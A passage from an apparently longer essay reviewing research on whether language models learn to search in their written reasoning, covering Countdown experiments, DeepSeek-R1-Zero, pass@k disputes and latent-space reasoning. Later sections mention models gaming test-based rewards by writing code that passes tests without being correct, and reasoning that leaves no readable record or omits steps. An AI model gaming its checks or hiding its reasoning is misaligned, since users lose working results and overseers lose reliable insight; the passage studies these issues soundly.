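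The model trained on searches solved 51.27% of new problems, while the model trained on clean solutions solved 25.73%, even though the latter was trained on far more correct answers. The search-trained model did slightly worse than the average hand-written strategy, but its task was harder because it also had to do the arithmetic and keep track of the remaining numbers. The states it visited did not closely match those of any single hand-written strategy.

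Gandhi and colleagues trained the model further, either on its own successful searches or with a reward for correct, short searches. Accuracy rose by five or six percentage points. The improved models solved about 36% of a sample of training problems that the original recorded search had failed to solve, and about 4% of problems that none of the 12 strategies could solve.

The experiment shows that a transformer can learn to search in text from examples, but not that training produces search unaided, because the programmers supplied the search procedures. The records listed the states the search visited but omitted the heuristic scores that decided the order, so the model still had to learn its own way of judging which states were promising.

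### Rewarding only the answer

The Chinese company DeepSeek went further and removed the examples. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its researchers took a model that had trained on existing text and rewarded it only for a correct final answer and for keeping to a set format. Simple rules or software tests did the checking. The prompt told the model to reason before answering but not how. (DeepSeek called this version R1-Zero. The released R1 also learned from curated examples.)

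For each question, the model wrote 16 responses. Training compared each response's reward r with those of the other responses to the same question, using the advantage

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.

If 4 of the 16 responses are correct and receive a reward of 1 while the others receive 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct response then has an advantage of about 1.73, and each wrong one about −0.58. Gradient descent makes the correct responses more probable and the wrong ones less probable. A response that starts with an error and then corrects it receives the same reward as one that is right from the start. If all 16 are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question, because no response did better than the rest.

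Over training, accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. The researchers counted ten words that suggest second thoughts, such as "mistake", "retry" and "check", and found five to seven times as many by the end of training as at the start. The word "wait" hardly appeared early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

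The word counts are weaker evidence than the scores. Longer responses contain more of most words, and the engineers doubled the length limit at step 8,200, close to when "wait" became common. A model can also write "wait" without then revising its reasoning. The experiment does show that a reward for correct answers can lead to much longer reasoning with more frequent revisions, even when no one demonstrates such reasoning during that training.

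### What a model needs before it can improve

The same reward can help one model more than another. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave two models with about 3 billion parameters identical reinforcement learning on Countdown. Both started with similarly low accuracy, but Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% and Llama-3.2-3B only 30%.

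They attributed the gap to four habits: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backward from the target. All four appear in the trace above, and Qwen showed them much more often than Llama before reinforcement learning. To test whether the habits caused the improvement, the researchers first fine-tuned Llama on a small set of Countdown solutions, written by another language model, that displayed them. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen.

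Two controls make the explanation more convincing. Llama improved just as much when the example solutions showed the habits but reached wrong answers. It stayed at about 30–35% when the examples contained only placeholder text of the same length. So neither correct examples nor extra tokens explain the gain. In the version of Llama that had seen all four habits, reinforcement learning then strengthened checking and backtracking and weakened the other two.

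Gandhi and colleagues found that these habits are rare even in collections of mathematical web pages. They selected pages that showed the habits, rewrote them as questions with worked answers, and trained Llama on them. Llama later improved about as much as Qwen. This supports part of the argument from predicting optimizers. People's written problem-solving can teach a model to search, but only where the text includes the attempts as well as the result.

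### New abilities or better odds

A model learns nothing from a question if all its responses fail, so reinforcement learning may only make existing abilities more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

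Two imaginary problems show what can happen. Suppose training makes the model much better at A but eliminates its rare successes on B.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A, one attempt | 5% | 60% |
| Problem B, one attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average, one attempt | 3.5% | 30% |
| Average, 256 attempts | 99.7% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but their base models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. The base models could solve nearly all the problems that the trained models could. Lucky guesses explain little of this, because the base model had produced a valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 very hard school-level problems that it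 had answered correctly at least once. By contrast, learning from a stronger model's written solutions raised the share of problems solved at every number of attempts.

Later experiments reproduce parts of this result. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model solved only after training and found that the base model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), one run on a 14-billion-parameter model raised pass@1 by 2.1 points, while pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) notes that pass@1 can also improve because the model finishes within the token limit, and reports that models rarely learn to solve problems that were out of reach before.

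The best evidence on the other side comes from an artificial task in which the researchers could check every step. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a transformer from scratch to rewrite strings by fixed rules, such as replacing "dff" with "b". They then rewarded it for reducing a string to the right single letter within 256 tokens. The harder problems could not be solved one step at a time within that limit. On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each, while the trained model could solve such problems within 16 attempts.

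In an experiment by Abdulsalam and colleagues, a language model trained with reinforcement learning invented valid shortcuts that combine several rules in one step. A version of the experiment with Qwen3-4B, on simplifying logical circuits, gave similar results, and the model applied one type of shortcut that it had never needed in training. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning builds procedures from ingredients already in the base model. These procedures are closer to heuristics than to search, though, because the model learned to skip steps, which reduces how much it has to search.

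Scale and the type of task also seem to matter. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model and found that pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept rising. They describe this as a phase of discovery followed by one of sharpening. For agents that use tools over several rounds, *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that the trained agent's lead over its base model grew with the number of attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found. Most of the improvement came from better use of retrieved information, not from better choices about what to look up. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), suggests that training mostly sharpens existing behaviour where the base model already succeeds and may produce new behaviour on tasks near the limit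 of its ability.

The outcome of this dispute doesn't determine whether these models are learned optimizers. If a base model backtracks in one response out of fifty, and reinforcement learning makes it backtrack whenever a problem is hard, it now searches routinely, even if it solves nothing that the base model couldn't solve in a thousand attempts. A higher pass@1 alone doesn't show that a model searches more, because training may instead have made the right first step more probable. In that case, gradient descent did the searching and the model has only amortised the result, in Millidge's sense.

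### Reasoning without words

Choosing a written token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits of information and commits the text to one continuation. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024) describes a model, Coconut, that takes its own internal activations as its next input without first turning them into a word. On a set of logical puzzles that require planning, Coconut did better than a model that reasoned in words. The researchers found that a single step of this continuous reasoning could represent several possible next steps at once, and they interpret this as breadth-first search.

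*Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) examined this in a small model that had to find which points on a map could be reached from a starting point. After *i* continuous steps, the model's activations were much more similar to the representations of points within *i* connections of the start than to those of points further away. They were most similar to those of the points reached last, at the edge of the explored area. The pattern appeared in several training runs.

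This is what a breadth-first search would store, but similarity alone doesn't show that the model uses each stored point to choose its answer. The method resembles the way the small transformers of Saparov and colleagues build growing sets of reachable points, but it uses repeated passes instead of extra layers. If developers adopted it widely, models could search for longer without leaving a readable record.

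### Search by the surrounding program

Some of what looks like search by a model may be done by the software around it. DeepSeek's R1-Zero scored 77.9% on AIME 2024 with one response per problem. Having a separate program choose the most common answer among several responses raised the score to 86.7%.

| Arrangement | Source of the options | What selects among them |
|---|---|---|
| One written chain of thought | The model | The model |
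| Majority vote | Many separate runs | A program that counts answers |
| Tree-search program | The model proposes next steps | A fixed algorithm, often using the model's scores |
| Parallel agents and a proof checker | Many agents | The checker |

Suppose 3,000 agents independently attempt a proof, each with a 0.1% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. If a proof checker then picks out the valid proof, the whole system has searched successfully, even if each agent followed a single line of reasoning. Engineers designed that selection, just as they designed AlphaGo's tree search, so the result is weak evidence of a learned optimizer. Pass@k has the same structure, because the test counts a correct answer even if the model may be unable to recognise it as correct.

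The boundary is less clear when a model manages the other agents. If it decides how to divide a problem, which approaches to abandon and when to start new attempts, the strategy is learned, although ordinary software runs the agents. One could test this by replacing only the managing model. If the pattern of attempts changes to suit each problem, the model is doing part of the search.

Long-running agents also mix selection with control, in Demski's terms. A programming agent can try many edits to a file, running the tests and undoing each edit, but an agent that sends an email gets only one attempt. To search before an irreversible action, an agent has to predict the consequences in its text or its activations.

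### What the search is for

Written search fits much of the 2019 definition of a learned optimizer. In the Countdown trace, the model generates options, evaluates them and keeps the one that reaches 32, and with training like DeepSeek's, nobody programs this procedure. The main difficulty is the word "internal". Much of the search takes place outside the network, so whether it counts as internal depends on whether the system includes the text the network writes and reads. If it does, the search is internal and the objective is explicit. Including the text seems better, since the network produces it and needs it to complete the search, much as a person may need paper to solve a puzzle but is still the one solving it.

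The objective in the trace comes from the prompt and changes from puzzle to puzzle. Written search is therefore more like the retargetable subroutine Wentworth described than an optimizer with one fixed goal.

Still, the criterion that governs the search may differ from the one in the prompt. The user may want a correct program, while the training reward depends on a set of tests. A model that searches for code that passes the tests earns the same reward as one that searches for correct code when the tests are thorough, and may earn more when they are not. DeepSeek had a related reason for not using learned models to judge its reasoning tasks. When it used one to reward helpfulness, the reward kept rising while the language model's performance on programming problems fell.

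The string-rewriting experiment is a small example of the same gap. The reward required the right final letter and a consistent format, but not valid steps. When Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a model only to imitate its own successful attempts, it learned many invalid shortcuts as well as valid ones. Reinforcement learning, which also penalised patterns common in failed attempts, produced fewer invalid shortcuts. The training method can therefore affect which criterion a model learns, even when the tasks and the definition of success are the same.

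### How much of the search the text shows

Written reasoning carries out some of a model's computation. In Li and colleagues' construction, a wrong token would corrupt every later gate that reads it, and in the Countdown experiments placeholder text did not help. But a reward for the final answer does not directly reward an accurate or complete description of that computation.

Qwen's training on Countdown shows that a model can stop writing out part of its search. At first, the model wrote down its checks, noting for example that 8 × 35 is 280 and therefore too high. Later it listed one attempt after another until it reached the target, without saying why the earlier ones failed. It still had to detect which attempt was right, so it presumably evaluated them in its activations.

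A model can also write more than its computation requires. Tang and colleagues found that their model's responses kept growing during training, even on easy questions that it already answered correctly. They trace this partly to a loss that gave long responses more weight. Length is therefore a poor measure of how much a model searches. The model also began to label its steps, which they interpret as a sign that it plans each passage before writing it. The labels could equally be a habit of style. Distinguishing the two would require the kind of intervention that Lindsey and colleagues used on the carrot poem.

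A simpler test is to change an intermediate result in the Countdown trace, say from 5 to 6, and let the model continue. If it goes on to 6 + 3 = 9 and drops the plan to multiply by 4, the written number was guiding the search. If it still writes 8 × 4 = 32, it had found the solution outside the written text, perhaps before it wrote the first line. The researcher would then need to look at the activations to learn whether the model had compared alternatives or recognised a familiar puzzle.
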